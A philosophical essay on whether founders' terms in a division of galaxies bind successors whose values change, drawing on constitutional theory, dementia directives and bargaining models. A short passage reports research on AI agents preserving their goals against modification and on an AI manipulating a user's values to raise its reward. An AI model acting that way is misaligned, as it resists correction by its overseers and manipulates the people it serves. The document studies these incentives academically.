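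Madison's comparison of debts and benefits is harder to use when values have changed. The founders of the majority party thought the galaxies they gave up were worth almost nothing, but their successors may think the loss outweighs everything they have inherited. Almost any deal the founders freely made will pass the test if their valuation counts, while using the successors' valuation lets a party get out of a deal just by coming to want more. Rawls's view that wanting something intensely gives nobody a larger claim to it supports using the founders' valuation for shares. It has less bearing on terms like the ban, where the successors aren't asking for more of anything.

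Madison also relied on tacit assent, which he inferred wherever people don't openly object. He pointed out that majority rule itself requires it, because a majority can bind a minority only if everybody has accepted majority rule, and people who reach adulthood in a society have never voted on that. So Jefferson's scheme, in which each generation makes its own laws by majority vote, also depends on tacit assent.

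If a successor collected B's 30% for centuries without complaint, that would be some evidence that it accepted the terms. But Madison's inference from silence fails once the successor openly rejects the ban. A and C would then have to argue that taking the share amounts to accepting the terms, whatever the successor says. That argument is strong only if the successor could reasonably have declined the share, which it could not if its people already live in those galaxies and have nowhere else to go.

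### Constitutions and the Ulysses comparison

Defenders of constitutions that are hard to amend have often compared them to Ulysses's ropes. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes an early version from Spinoza, who noted that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal established laws. The comparison is supposed to explain how a people can rule itself and yet be unable to do what most of it currently wants. Stephen Holmes, in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, answers that rules laid down in advance can give people powers as well as restrain them. Voters who don't have to argue afresh about how to hold an election can use the election to decide something. This gives B's founders a good reason to fix how B will make its decisions, but a much weaker reason to fix what B will decide.

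Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison between Ulysses and constitutions for two main reasons, according to *Constitutional Precommitment* (2009). First, Ulysses judges better before he hears the Sirens than while he is listening to them, but citizens who later disagree about what a right requires are not under a spell. Second, Ulysses's sailors only have to carry out an order, without using their own judgment, whereas the judges who enforce a right have to decide what it means.

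Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) gives the example of Bridget, who has wavered between religious views. She settles on one, locks up her theology books and gives the key to a friend, with instructions never to return it. A few months later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. A friend who refuses her takes sides between two views that she has honestly held. This differs from keeping car keys from a drunk, because Bridget's judgment hasn't failed.

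B's successors are like Bridget if they come to doubt, after careful thought, that pleasure is the only good. An enforcer that holds them to the pleasure clause sides with the founders, even though the successors may have the better argument. The enforcer would also have to interpret the clause, because B's two branches disagree about which pleasure is finest. It could hardly carry out the founders' order without forming its own opinion about pleasure.

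These objections apply much less to the 30% limit. B accepted the limit as its side of a bargain, not as protection against its own future weakness, so the limit's force doesn't depend on whether the founders had better judgment than their successors. An enforcer can also measure matter and energy without judging what is good. The objections apply partly to the ban on simulated minds. B owes A the ban regardless of whose judgment is better, but after ten thousand years somebody will have to decide what counts as a mind.

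In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster treated constitutions, with some reservations, as a way for a society to bind itself. He later decided that he had still taken the idea too seriously, because ideas that make sense for one person can mislead when people apply them to groups. One influence was the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster raises the same doubt about legislatures that write constitutions, since they may be restraining others to enlarge their own freedom of action rather than restraining themselves.

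The pleasure clause binds people who never agreed to it, though it looks like self-binding because the founders and their successors are both called B. Perhaps 60% of the founders voted for it and 40% against. In that case it bound the dissenters from the first day, and it will later bind people who weren't alive for the vote. The founders also distrusted their successors' opinions, rather than their own strength as Ulysses did.

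Elster's point also applies to the 30% limit, because the founders of all three parties were binding people who had no say. But the limit gives each party's successors something in return. B's successors may not take A's galaxies, but their own are protected from A's successors. The pleasure clause restricts B's successors without giving them anything in return.

Jed Rubenfeld's *Freedom and Time* (2001) defends binding commitments on different grounds. Rubenfeld thinks Jefferson was wrong to locate self-government in the will of the people alive at any one moment. Someone who always did what they most wanted at that instant could never write a book or keep up a marriage, and Rubenfeld doesn't regard that as freedom. He argues that self-government takes time because it means making commitments and living by them after one's wishes have changed. A nation likewise governs itself over generations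 by living up to commitments it has given itself. On this account, an old commitment can bind later citizens even when their judgment isn't impaired, because the commitment is theirs.

This is the best argument for giving the pleasure clause some authority, but it works only if the B of ten thousand years later is the same people that made the commitment. It fits a party with continuing institutions and a sense of its own history much better than a scattered group of people who once shared a belief. The pleasure clause also differs from a marriage because it commits B to an opinion rather than a person. Staying in a marriage through a change of feeling can be admirable, but it is much harder to admire acting for ever on a claim that one now believes is false. A people that could never reconsider its commitments would also not be governing itself in Rubenfeld's sense.

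In *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) objects to both sides' assumption that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If she is right, critics need to show more than that B's founders were binding other people. The founders' defenders would still need to explain why a term has authority over people who didn't choose it. They can cite peace and the other parties' restraint in support of the 30% limit, but neither supports the pleasure clause.

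### Instructions to a later self with dementia

An advance directive is a document in which someone says what medical care they want if they become unable to decide. It is probably the closest everyday equivalent to the pleasure clause, because it applies a person's earlier values to their care when they may no longer hold those values. Philosophers have argued about it mainly in cases of dementia.

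Much of the argument concerns Margo, a real patient whom a medical student named Andrew Firlik described. She had advanced Alzheimer's disease, listened to the same songs again and again, and was one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing treatment that would prolong her life with dementia. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) distinguished considering such a patient as she is now from considering her in the light of her whole life, of which dementia is only the last stage, and he favored the second approach.

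The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out Dworkin's reasons. Experiential interests are interests in enjoying something, and they end when a person can no longer enjoy it. Critical interests are interests in making what one cares about a reality. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, which others can serve for his sake after he dies. Margo's wish not to live out her last years with dementia was a critical interest, and Dworkin thinks it is still hers although she has forgotten it. He argues that her earlier decisions keep their authority because she can no longer act out of conviction or a sense of who she is. He called this precedent autonomy.

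The law professor Rebecca Dresser defended the interests of the patient as she is now. She argued that a treatment decision can affect only the present and the future, so there is no point in serving interests the patient no longer has. She also argued that if dementia breaks the psychological links between the earlier and the present patient, the person who wrote the directive may be a different person. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she concluded that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy life and take part in it. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she also appealed to the duty to protect people with disabilities.

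Dworkin's boat example shows a gap in Dresser's argument about time. If B's founders cared about filling galaxies with pleasure, someone can still do that for their sake after they are gone. But the boat isn't someone else's home, so the example doesn't show that the founders' wishes should prevail over those of living people. For that, Dworkin needs his further claim that the later self can no longer form convictions of its own.

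The dispute resumed in 2020 with Walsh's *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*. Walsh pointed out that clinicians are very reluctant to follow directives that would harm a patient's present wellbeing, and argued that they are right to be. Walsh treats dementia as a transformative experience in L. A. Paul's sense, and regards the preferences that result as legitimate. Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, replied that clinicians' habits prove little, since many are unjustified. He also objected that Dworkin was writing about severe dementia, while Walsh's patients are at earlier stages and can still say what they want. He added that Paul never held that everyone should welcome a transformation, and that someone who doesn't value the discovery it brings has good reason to avoid it.

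Jongsma (2020), in *Losing Rather than Choosing*, defends advance directives on the ground that patients with dementia don't choose what they forget. An athlete who can no longer run after an accident may decide to care about other things, whereas a patient with dementia loses old values without deciding to. Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, doubts that choice matters so much, because people acquire most of their values from parents, schools and chance meetings. In Sergeant's example, Carl, a teacher, has nursed his grandmother through dementia and told his doctor not to prolong his life if he ever stops recognising his family. A car crash then wipes out his memories of her illness, and the instruction no longer makes sense to him. Carl didn't choose this change, but hardly anyone would hold him to his old wishes.

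The comparison with a division fails because reflection is supposed to improve judgment, whereas dementia impairs it. Dworkin gives the earlier self authority because it had the greater capacity for judgment. If B has reflected well, the later B has the greater capacity, so Dworkin's reasoning favours it. B's successors have also chosen their new values, so Jongsma's objection doesn't apply to them. *New VSED Advance Directive* concerns people who ask their carers to stop giving them food and drink once dementia is advanced. It argues that a patient who later reaches for food hasn't revoked the directive, because revoking a directive requires understanding it. B's successors may understand the pleasure clause better than the founders did. Persad himself accepts, in a post for the BMJ's blogs, that the same person may overrule an earlier directive if she still has enough capacity to decide.

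Persad (2019) also argues, in *Authority Without Identity*, that when dementia produces a different person, the earlier person keeps rights over the body because she lived in it. Even if this is right about bodies, it gives B's founders no rights over galaxies they never reached.

The analogy does hold for a party that declines. Suppose C's people spend five thousand years in their experience machines, until they are blissful and can't follow an argument. They would be much like Margo, and C's founders could reasonably have left instructions for that situation. For the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, it would still matter whether they value anything. She argues that a patient who can't find the bathroom but wants to help others by volunteering for research has values that deserve respect, even if other people must help her act on them.

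Instructions of this sort would need a test for when they take effect, and the founders shouldn't be able to fail their successors simply for disagreeing. One possible test is whether the successors can explain the clause they want to drop and the founders' reasons for it. This would distinguish people who had merely changed their minds, who would pass easily, from people lost in the machines.

This has little bearing on the 30% limit, because a directive mainly governs the patient's own treatment and gives no rights to others, such as a bank or neighbour. A patient's debts to others, such as a mortgage, remain binding even if she forgets them.

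Persad also gives a practical reason not to ignore founders' instructions altogether. People who can't rely on a directive may protect their wishes in worse ways, for instance by giving away their possessions early or by ending their lives while they can still decide. If B's founders believed that no clause would survive, they might send out machines with unalterable goals before anyone had reflected, or forbid their members to reflect. Later generations could therefore be freer if the founders' wishes had limited weight than if those wishes had none.

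### What successors owe for past sacrifices

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's theory gives earlier values some weight in a decision but does not let them settle it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), his summary of a book of the same name, describes a person as a collective of selves with different values. The present self makes the decisions for a while and then hands over to the next. *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) compares the present self to the head of a university department, who may favour their own projects a little but has to consider everyone else's. The present self has to consider future selves because its decisions affect them, and past selves if they made sacrifices from which it benefits.

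Pettigrew considers a man who has always meant to leave his estate to his family. Late in life, with dementia, he wants to leave it to a charity he has just heard about. His earlier selves made sacrifices to build up the estate, so they have some claim to a say in where it goes. They have a much weaker claim to a say if he was a lifelong atheist who now asks for a priest, or a vegetarian who now wants meat. Pettigrew admits it is hard to say when a sacrifice creates an obligation for someone who never asked for it. He thinks it sometimes does, as when people have a duty to pay taxes because others have paid theirs.

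The tax example fits the 30% limit well. A's and C's people hold back from B's galaxies, so B's people benefit and owe the same restraint in return. The estate example gives the pleasure clause a little support, since the founders obtained the share and cared what would happen to it. It gives the founders less say over how B's people live in the galaxies they inhabit, which is closer to the example of the priest and the meat.

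But it isn't clear that B's founders sacrificed anything. In Forethought's example, both states gain by signing, each by its own standards. Founders who went without something to pay for B's probes would have a stronger claim than founders who only signed a favourable deal.

How much a given weight would require B to give the founders' cause depends on how each side values galaxies. Suppose the founders' values have a weight of 0.3 in B's decisions and the successors' values 0.7, and neither side sees any value in the other's use of a galaxy. Pettigrew's method adds up the weighted values and chooses the option with the highest total. If each side values galaxies in proportion to their number, every galaxy adds more to the total in the successors' hands, so the founders' cause gets nothing. If each side values the logarithm of its number of galaxies, the total is highest when each cause gets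 a share equal to its weight. The founders' cause then gets 30% of B's galaxies, which is 9% of all the resources.

The theory doesn't explain where the 0.3 comes from. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes this point with Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can join a pension scheme that will irreversibly give a tenth of his payments to charity. He wants to join now, but knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should join, roughly because he is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired one. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should bind her more generous later self to buying portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more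 weight because they are better.

B's founders are in Fernanda's position if reflection improves their successors' values, and in Fernando's if it corrupts those values. The founders can't tell which will happen when they sign the agreement, and this is a reason to leave the weights open instead of writing them into it.

### Expiry, amendment and renegotiation

An agreement can allow for changes of mind by setting an expiry date, including a rule for amendments, or requiring the parties to renegotiate at fixed times. A term with an expiry date ends unless the parties renew it, while a term under an amendment rule continues unless enough of them agree to change it. Required renegotiation has the same effect as one of these two, depending on whether the term ends or continues when talks fail.

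Jefferson wanted laws to expire automatically. He expected the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike, and replied that repeal is much harder than it sounds. The people can't all assemble, their representatives are unequal and sometimes corrupt, and factions take control of the councils, so old laws survive after most people have turned against them. Madison answered that the same obstacles would make it hard to renew good laws in time. He predicted that most property rights would end at each deadline, and that people who wanted to restore the old arrangement would struggle violently with those who wanted a new one. As the date approached, property would lose value, people would have less reason to work hard, and the shrewd would profit from others' uncertainty.

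Madison's argument is very strong for shares. Forethought's suggestion of a first deal lasting about twenty years is close to Jefferson's 19 years, and it may suit two states dealing with fast-moving technology on one planet, but it can't suit galaxies. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so a probe sent there would still be on its way after 130,000 of Jefferson's terms. Nobody would know at launch who would own its destination, and everyone would want as many probes in flight as possible when each term ran out.

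Terms about use do less damage when they expire. If the pleasure clause lapsed, no boundary would move and no other party would lose anything it had bargained for. The end of the ban on simulated minds would matter more to A, especially if it were sudden, because nobody can undo past suffering.

An amendment rule has to specify whose consent is necessary. If the holders of a majority of the resources could change the shares, A and C could vote to take B's 30%. If a majority of the parties could change them, B could gain votes by splitting. Requiring the consent of any party that would lose resources avoids both problems, although it makes the shares nearly permanent. Amending the ban needs only A's consent. B could be allowed to amend the pleasure clause by its own procedures, which might require a long delay or a large majority so that a brief enthusiasm couldn't undo the clause.

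The choice between expiry and amendment also affects who compensates whom. Suppose B values the freedom to run simulated minds at 4 percentage points of the resources. A might value the ban at 2 points if A's fears have faded, or at 6 if A still feels strongly.

| Rule | Ban worth 2 points to A | Ban worth 6 points to A |
|---|---|---|
| The ban continues unless A agrees to drop it | B pays A between 2 and 4 points, and the ban ends | The ban continues and nobody pays |
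| The ban ends unless B agrees to renew it | The ban ends and nobody pays | A pays B between 4 and 6 points, and the ban continues |

If A and B bargain honestly, the ban survives in the same cases under both rules. But B accepted the ban as part of the original deal, so under the expiry rule A may pay for it twice. The amendment rule gives A a reason to hide that its values have changed. If A's people no longer care about simulated minds, they can still insist that they do and charge B up to 4 points to lift the ban. The expiry rule gives B a similar incentive, since B could threaten to run simulated minds it doesn't want just to make A pay.

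## Formal models of bargaining when beliefs and values change

A and B could work out what to trade for the ban on simulated minds because each knew what it wanted when they bargained. An agreement about the distant future also has to work after the parties' beliefs and values have changed. Mathematical models of such agreements usually have a single agent, such as an AI or a treaty organisation, that acts for everybody. The parties choose the agent's policy in advance, specifying what it will do after anything it might observe.

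### Shared beliefs and fixed weights

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would serve one party better without serving another worse. The economist John Harsanyi proved that when the parties have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of their utilities. For parties A, B and C, the sum is *w*A × *U*A + *w*B × *U*B + *w*C × *U*C. Each *U* measures how good an outcome is by one party's values. The weights add up to 1 and never change.

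Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explain geometrically where the weights come from. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities for two parties. The agent can draw lots between any two policies at the start, so every point on the straight line between them is also achievable, which makes the region of achievable points convex. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this region, so a straight line can touch the region there without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

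A party's weight can differ from its share of the galaxies. As in Pettigrew's theory, the two match if each party values the logarithm of its number of galaxies, but not if it values galaxies in proportion to their number. Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the parties to bargain over the weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier paper on the same problem, points out that a policy of serving one party and ignoring the other is Pareto-optimal, though no two nations would agree to it.

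### Different beliefs and moving weights

Fixed weights can leave everyone worse off when the parties predict different things. In the example both papers use, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them, a whole cake 30, and none 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red, Bob is 90% sure that it will look green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person every time.

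Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal agent must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the agent has since observed.

Suppose that A and B start with equal weights. A assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first probes finding microbes, and B assigns 0.3. If the probes find microbes, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Only the ratio matters, so we can rescale the weights to add up to 1, which gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. If the probes find nothing, A ends up with 0.125 and B with 0.875.

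Before the launch, A expects its weight to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. B, using its own probabilities, expects the same average for itself. Both are therefore happy to sign, although their weights can't both rise. The loser can lose almost all its weight, since four findings in a row that favor A, with these probabilities, would give A nearly 99% of the total. Critch and Russell add that such contracts help only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled. Critch also lists honesty as an unsolved problem, because a party might gain by misreporting its beliefs.

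The weights move because A and B made different predictions, not because their values changed. *U*A and *U*B stay as they were before the launch. If A and B had agreed in all their predictions, their weights would never have moved, even if everyone in B had since converted to a new religion. The agent would still serve the utilities that B gave it at the start, as the fixed-values rule requires.

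The parties could bet on a change of values, as on anything else the agent can observe. If A and B started with equal weights, B might put the probability that its members would give up their belief in pleasure at 0.1, while A put it at 0.4. If the members then gave it up, A's weight would become 0.8 and B's 0.2. B's old values would lose most of their weight because B had misjudged how firmly its members held them. The remaining 0.2 would still go to those old values, not to whatever the members had come to want.

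Critch also considers reading the weights as beliefs about which values are correct. On this reading, the agent acts as if either A or B is right about both the world and morality, so evidence for A's predictions also counts as evidence for A's values. Critch calls this reading a bit unnatural, but suggests that shifting weights might feel to the agent like finding the answer to a moral question. This would be a strange way to answer one, because the discovery of microbes, for example, has no bearing on whether pleasure is the only good.

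### Freezing values or letting them change

A change of values requires a separate calculation. In another division, party D holds 40% of the resources. D thinks there is a 25% chance that reflection will replace its values, and that a successor with new values would use resources only a tenth as well by D's present values. D can leave its successor free to act on new values or bind it to the present ones. If D values resources in proportion to their amount and judges by its present values, a free successor is worth 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.31, and a bound one is worth 0.40.

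By this reckoning, D should freeze its values. It should be willing to give up to nine percentage points for a reliable way to do so, because it values 31% held by a bound successor as much as 40% held by a free one.

Computer scientists have studied the same incentive in artificial agents. In 2008 Omohundro argued that any intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised the argument and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects and judges them by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent of roughly this kind will not choose to change its utility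 function.

D might instead judge the future by the correct values, and think that if reflection changes its own values, that will be because they were mistaken. A free successor then pursues the correct values in every case, and is worth 0.40. A bound successor pursues them only in the 75% of cases where D was already right. In the other 25% it realises them a tenth as well, so it is worth 0.31 overall. D should now permit reflection, and should be willing to give up as much as nine points to avoid having its successor bound.

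| Value to D of its 40% | Any change would be a loss | Any change would correct an error | Both equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free successor | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.355 |
| Bound successor | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.355 |

The better choice depends on whether a change in D's values is more likely to be a correction than a corruption. The chance that they will change at all affects only how much is at stake. The threshold is exactly one half only because the example treats the two kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If D's present values would realise the correct ones half as well, instead of a tenth as well, binding the successor would do less harm, and D should permit reflection only if it thinks at least 64% of possible changes would be corrections. D could do better than either extreme by permitting only the kinds of reflection it trusts, which is the purpose of conditions such as a ban on outside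 manipulation.

In practice, D would need its neighbours' help to enforce a freeze. A neighbour that expected reflection to move D's values towards its own would want D to remain free to change, and might demand a lot in return for helping to enforce the freeze.

### Whose values the calculation should use

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem arises even for one person. In its example, an AI can make Bob a believer in conspiracy theories by exposing him to them. Bob now wants the AI never to do this, even if he becomes a believer. If he became one, he would want the AI always to do it, even if he later stopped believing, so no policy is best by both sets of values.

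One option is to judge each moment by the values Bob holds at that moment. The first exposure then counts as a loss of 100 and each later one as a gain of 100, so the AI does best by converting him if there are more than two steps. An enforcer told to satisfy whatever B currently values would likewise have a reason to steer B towards tastes that 30% of the galaxies could easily satisfy. Judging everything by Bob's initial values protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, the AI would keep him a believer permanently.

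Most people will side with the sceptical Bob. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right standard. The two columns of D's figures illustrate this, since they differ only in what D thinks a change would mean. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight standards for judging an AI when a person's values change. Each either encouraged influence the person might not want or was so cautious that in many settings the AI could do nothing.

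*Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) models a planner who acts for a group. At each step, the planner adds up the members' current utilities and tries to maximize the total over the long run. Each member stays in the sum even if their values change, which resembles the membership rule.

This method has awkward consequences for a division. The planner may reject an option that every member currently prefers because another leads to a higher total utility later. Kulkarni and Neth accept this as a drawback of looking ahead. But the later total might be higher only because the chosen option had made people easier to please. The planner also adds utilities on a common scale, so a member who came to want everything ten times as strongly would count ten times as much. Rawls denied that strong wants create larger claims, and A and C would probably deny it too if B's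 wants had grown.

### Moral theories as the parties

In some other models, the parties are moral theories, and one person is undecided between them. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence, or degree of belief, in a theory that favours global health charities, and 40% in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. Suppose that, under each theory, each percent of her giving is worth 5 units if it goes to the favoured cause and 1 unit if it goes to the other. If she gives *h*% to health and the rest to climate, the expected moral value is 260 + 0.8*h*, which is highest when all the money goes to health. Lloyd thinks a split of 60% to health and 40% to climate is more appropriate.

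On Lloyd's property-rights approach, the banker should imagine each theory as an economic agent that owns a share of her resources proportional to her credence in it. The agents can spend their shares as they like or trade with one another, and she should do whatever results. A theory's share doesn't change if the theory becomes a hundred times more emphatic, so this approach avoids the problem of the member whose wants grow tenfold.

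Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt had earlier considered a bargaining approach without property. As Lloyd describes it, greater credence gives a theory more leverage, and the result depends on what each theory would get if they failed to agree. That fallback could be a lottery that each theory wins with a probability equal to the person's credence in it. A risk-averse theory does badly under this rule. If the health theory would accept 36% of the money for certain instead of a 60% chance of all of it, bargaining leaves it with about half. In a division of the future, the party most averse to losing everything could likewise bargain away part of its share.

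In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. Jenny has equal credence in two theories and must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping homeless people. One theory puts most weight on how she spends the money, and the other on whether she kills. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each prevails on the decision it gives more weight, so Jenny lets the two die and funds work on extinction. If they bargain over one decision at a time, they have nothing to trade, and a coin toss settles each decision.

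Kaczmarek and colleagues think the bargaining should cover any plan the person can decide on now, which in Jenny's case includes both decisions. For a division of the future, this is a reason to prefer one broad agreement to a series of narrow ones. A broad agreement also settles more questions before anyone has reflected on them.

### Whether a share should follow belief

When a person's moral views change, the theories stay the same, but the person shifts credence from one to another. Lloyd thinks the theories' shares should shift accordingly, because nobody should be governed by "the dead hand" of their past credences.

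This is harder to accept once the theories have made deals. In one of Lloyd's examples, a person with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and will receive another 100 later. The first theory places the most value on something the person can buy only now, and the second on something available only later. The second therefore trades its 50 units now for the first's 50 units later. By each theory's measure, the trade raises the value of the result from 750 to 1,100.

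Before the later units arrive, the person's credence in the second theory might fall to 10%. Under Lloyd's rule, the person should then work out what the theories would have agreed if the credences had always been 90% and 10%. The second theory would direct about 51 of the later units under his method of settling prices, instead of the 100 it had expected, even though it has already given up its half of the earlier units.

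Inside one person's head this is fairly harmless, because the money always belonged to the person and a theory can't suffer from a broken promise. But the members of a party to a division can. If B's people had given up galaxies early in return for more later, and half of them then left for another creed, the rest could reasonably object to losing the later galaxies.

Lloyd applies the same rule to new evidence about facts. In another example, the theories make a deal that partly insures one of them against a 20% chance that the person will receive 100 more units. The deal would spend 75.21 of those units in the way that theory prefers. But under this rule, once the units arrive, the person should follow the deal the theories would have made if the units had been certain from the start, which spends only 55.04 of them that way.

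Lloyd's rule conflicts with Critch and Russell's result, which depends on the agent honoring bets. Bob would not have bet on a green cake if he had known it would look red, so under that rule the robot should halve the cake after all. Forethought's two states signed because neither knew which would win. If the winner could later insist on the terms it would have accepted had it known it would win, the loser would get almost nothing. Parties who want the benefits of betting or insurance therefore have to remain bound by some of their earlier beliefs.

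If shares follow credence, each party may also become too eager for reflection. Lloyd imagines an infallible oracle that can tell a person which of two theories is true. In Lloyd's model, each theory has an agent who is certain that it is true. Without the oracle, the agents would settle on a compromise that each values at 900. With it, all the resources would go to whatever the true theory favours, which that theory's agent values at 1,000 and the other agent at −1,000. Each agent expects the oracle to confirm its own theory, so each would give up as much as 100 to consult it. For the same reason, A, B and C might agree to let their shares follow later opinion, because each expects everyone to adopt its own view.

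A fallible oracle would be much less attractive. If each agent thinks the oracle has a chance *e* of naming the wrong theory, the agent expects 1,000 × (1 − *e*) − 1,000 × *e*, which drops below 900 once *e* is more than 5%. The better the available compromise, the more reliable reflection must be before a party should stake its share on the outcome.

### The party each model assumes

Each model has an answer to the entitlement question before the calculation starts, because whoever builds it has to decide what stays fixed.

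| Model | What stays fixed | What can change | Whom or what the model serves after B's values change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Each party's utilities | The parties' weights | B's original values |
| Kulkarni and Neth | The list of members | Each member's utilities | B's members, whatever they now value |
| Lloyd | The content of each theory | The person's credence in it | The theories the person now believes |

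Lloyd's answer depends on a person who owns the resources and weighs the theories, and there is no such person in the case of A, B and C. If humanity as a whole owned the resources and only lent them to value systems, it would make sense for the shares to change as people's beliefs changed. But a party that thought its share belonged to its values would reject that description of the agreement.

The models also give little guidance on splits, because the list of parties or members is the same at the end as at the beginning. A rule for dividing B's share between two branches has to come from elsewhere. Critch and Russell likewise leave the authority question open. Their agent carries out the policy it was given. They note that real principals usually continue to exist and may try to control the agent later, but they leave modelling this to future work.

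D's decision about whether to reflect also depends on the entitlement question. The figures of 0.31 and 0.40 assume that D's successor keeps the 40% whatever it comes to value. If the other parties could take the share from a successor with new values and use it for things D considers worthless, a free successor would be worth only 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. D would then do slightly better by binding its successor (0.31), even if D were sure that any change would correct a mistake.

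## Experiments on whether people think claims and duties survive a change of values

D could count on its 40% only if its neighbours kept respecting the share after D's values changed. That depends partly on whether they would still regard the changed party as D. Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments on how people judge similar changes in individuals, though none asked participants to allocate galaxies. Most participants read a short story about brain surgery and said whether the patient was still the same person, still owed money or still deserved care.

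### Which changes seem to replace a person

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, gave 148 Americans a story set in 2049 about Jim, an accountant who survives a car crash because surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain. In one version, Jim thinks and acts as he did before. In each of the other four, he has lost one thing, which is either the ability to recognise objects, his memories, all his desires, or his moral conscience. Without a conscience, he can't judge right from wrong and isn't moved by other people's suffering. Each participant read one version and rated how far they agreed that the patient "is still Jim", from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 for the unchanged Jim, 2.7 when he lost object recognition, 3.7 when he lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience. Only the loss of conscience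 moved the average past the neutral point of 4, and only by 0.8.

Other stories produced much the same pattern. Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 people to rate, from 0 to 100%, how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. They also asked 79 people to imagine meeting an old friend after 40 years and rate how much each change in him altered his "true self".

| Kind of trait | A pill removes the trait (average %) | A friend has changed over 40 years (average %) |
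|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61 | 62 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 |
| Memory | 39 | 36 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 |
| Perception | 38 | 30 |

In two further studies, participants thought moral traits were the most likely to move with a soul into a new body and to survive reincarnation. Whether they believed in souls or reincarnation made no difference.

The story about the friend comes closest to drift, because he changes slowly and without surgery. But the moral traits in it were mostly virtues and vices, such as honesty and cruelty. B's members could stop believing that pleasure is the only good and remain just as honest and kind. Only a few items on the lists resemble convictions, and their scores show no consistent pattern. Losing religious piety after taking a pill averaged 52%, less than losing shyness (57%). A friend's becoming spiritual averaged 64%, slightly more than his becoming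 selfish (63%). It is hard to predict from these scores how people would judge a party that had changed its creed.

Feldman and Wong (2025) repeated Strohminger and Nichols's work and added comparisons with ideology and religion, which are closer to what a party would be changing. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this replication of *The essential moral self* as successful. Heiphetz and colleagues (2018) also found the effect in children aged eight to ten. Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity*, describe a survey that found it among relatives of patients with degenerative diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, and relatives of patients who had it saw the patient as more of a different person than relatives of patients with other conditions did.

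### Dissimilar, or somebody else

Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, argued that many of these experiments fail to separate similarity from identity. A person can change enormously and still be the same person, just as identical twins can be very alike and still be two people. Someone who denies that the patient "is still Jim" may mean only that Jim is very unlike his old self. In their example, Bob is generous and kind to animals at 20 but later robs stores and kicks dogs, yet he still has the same birthday and still owes his taxes.

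English uses "the same" both for being the very same individual and for being the same in character, which makes the two easy to confuse. Lithuanian has separate phrases for them, *tas pats* and *toks pats*. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) describes an experiment in which Lithuanian participants became significantly more willing to say that someone who had lost their memories was the same person when this contrast was made explicit. The experiment concerned memory rather than morality, but it suggests that some English-speaking participants had been reporting that a person was dissimilar, not that they were a different individual.

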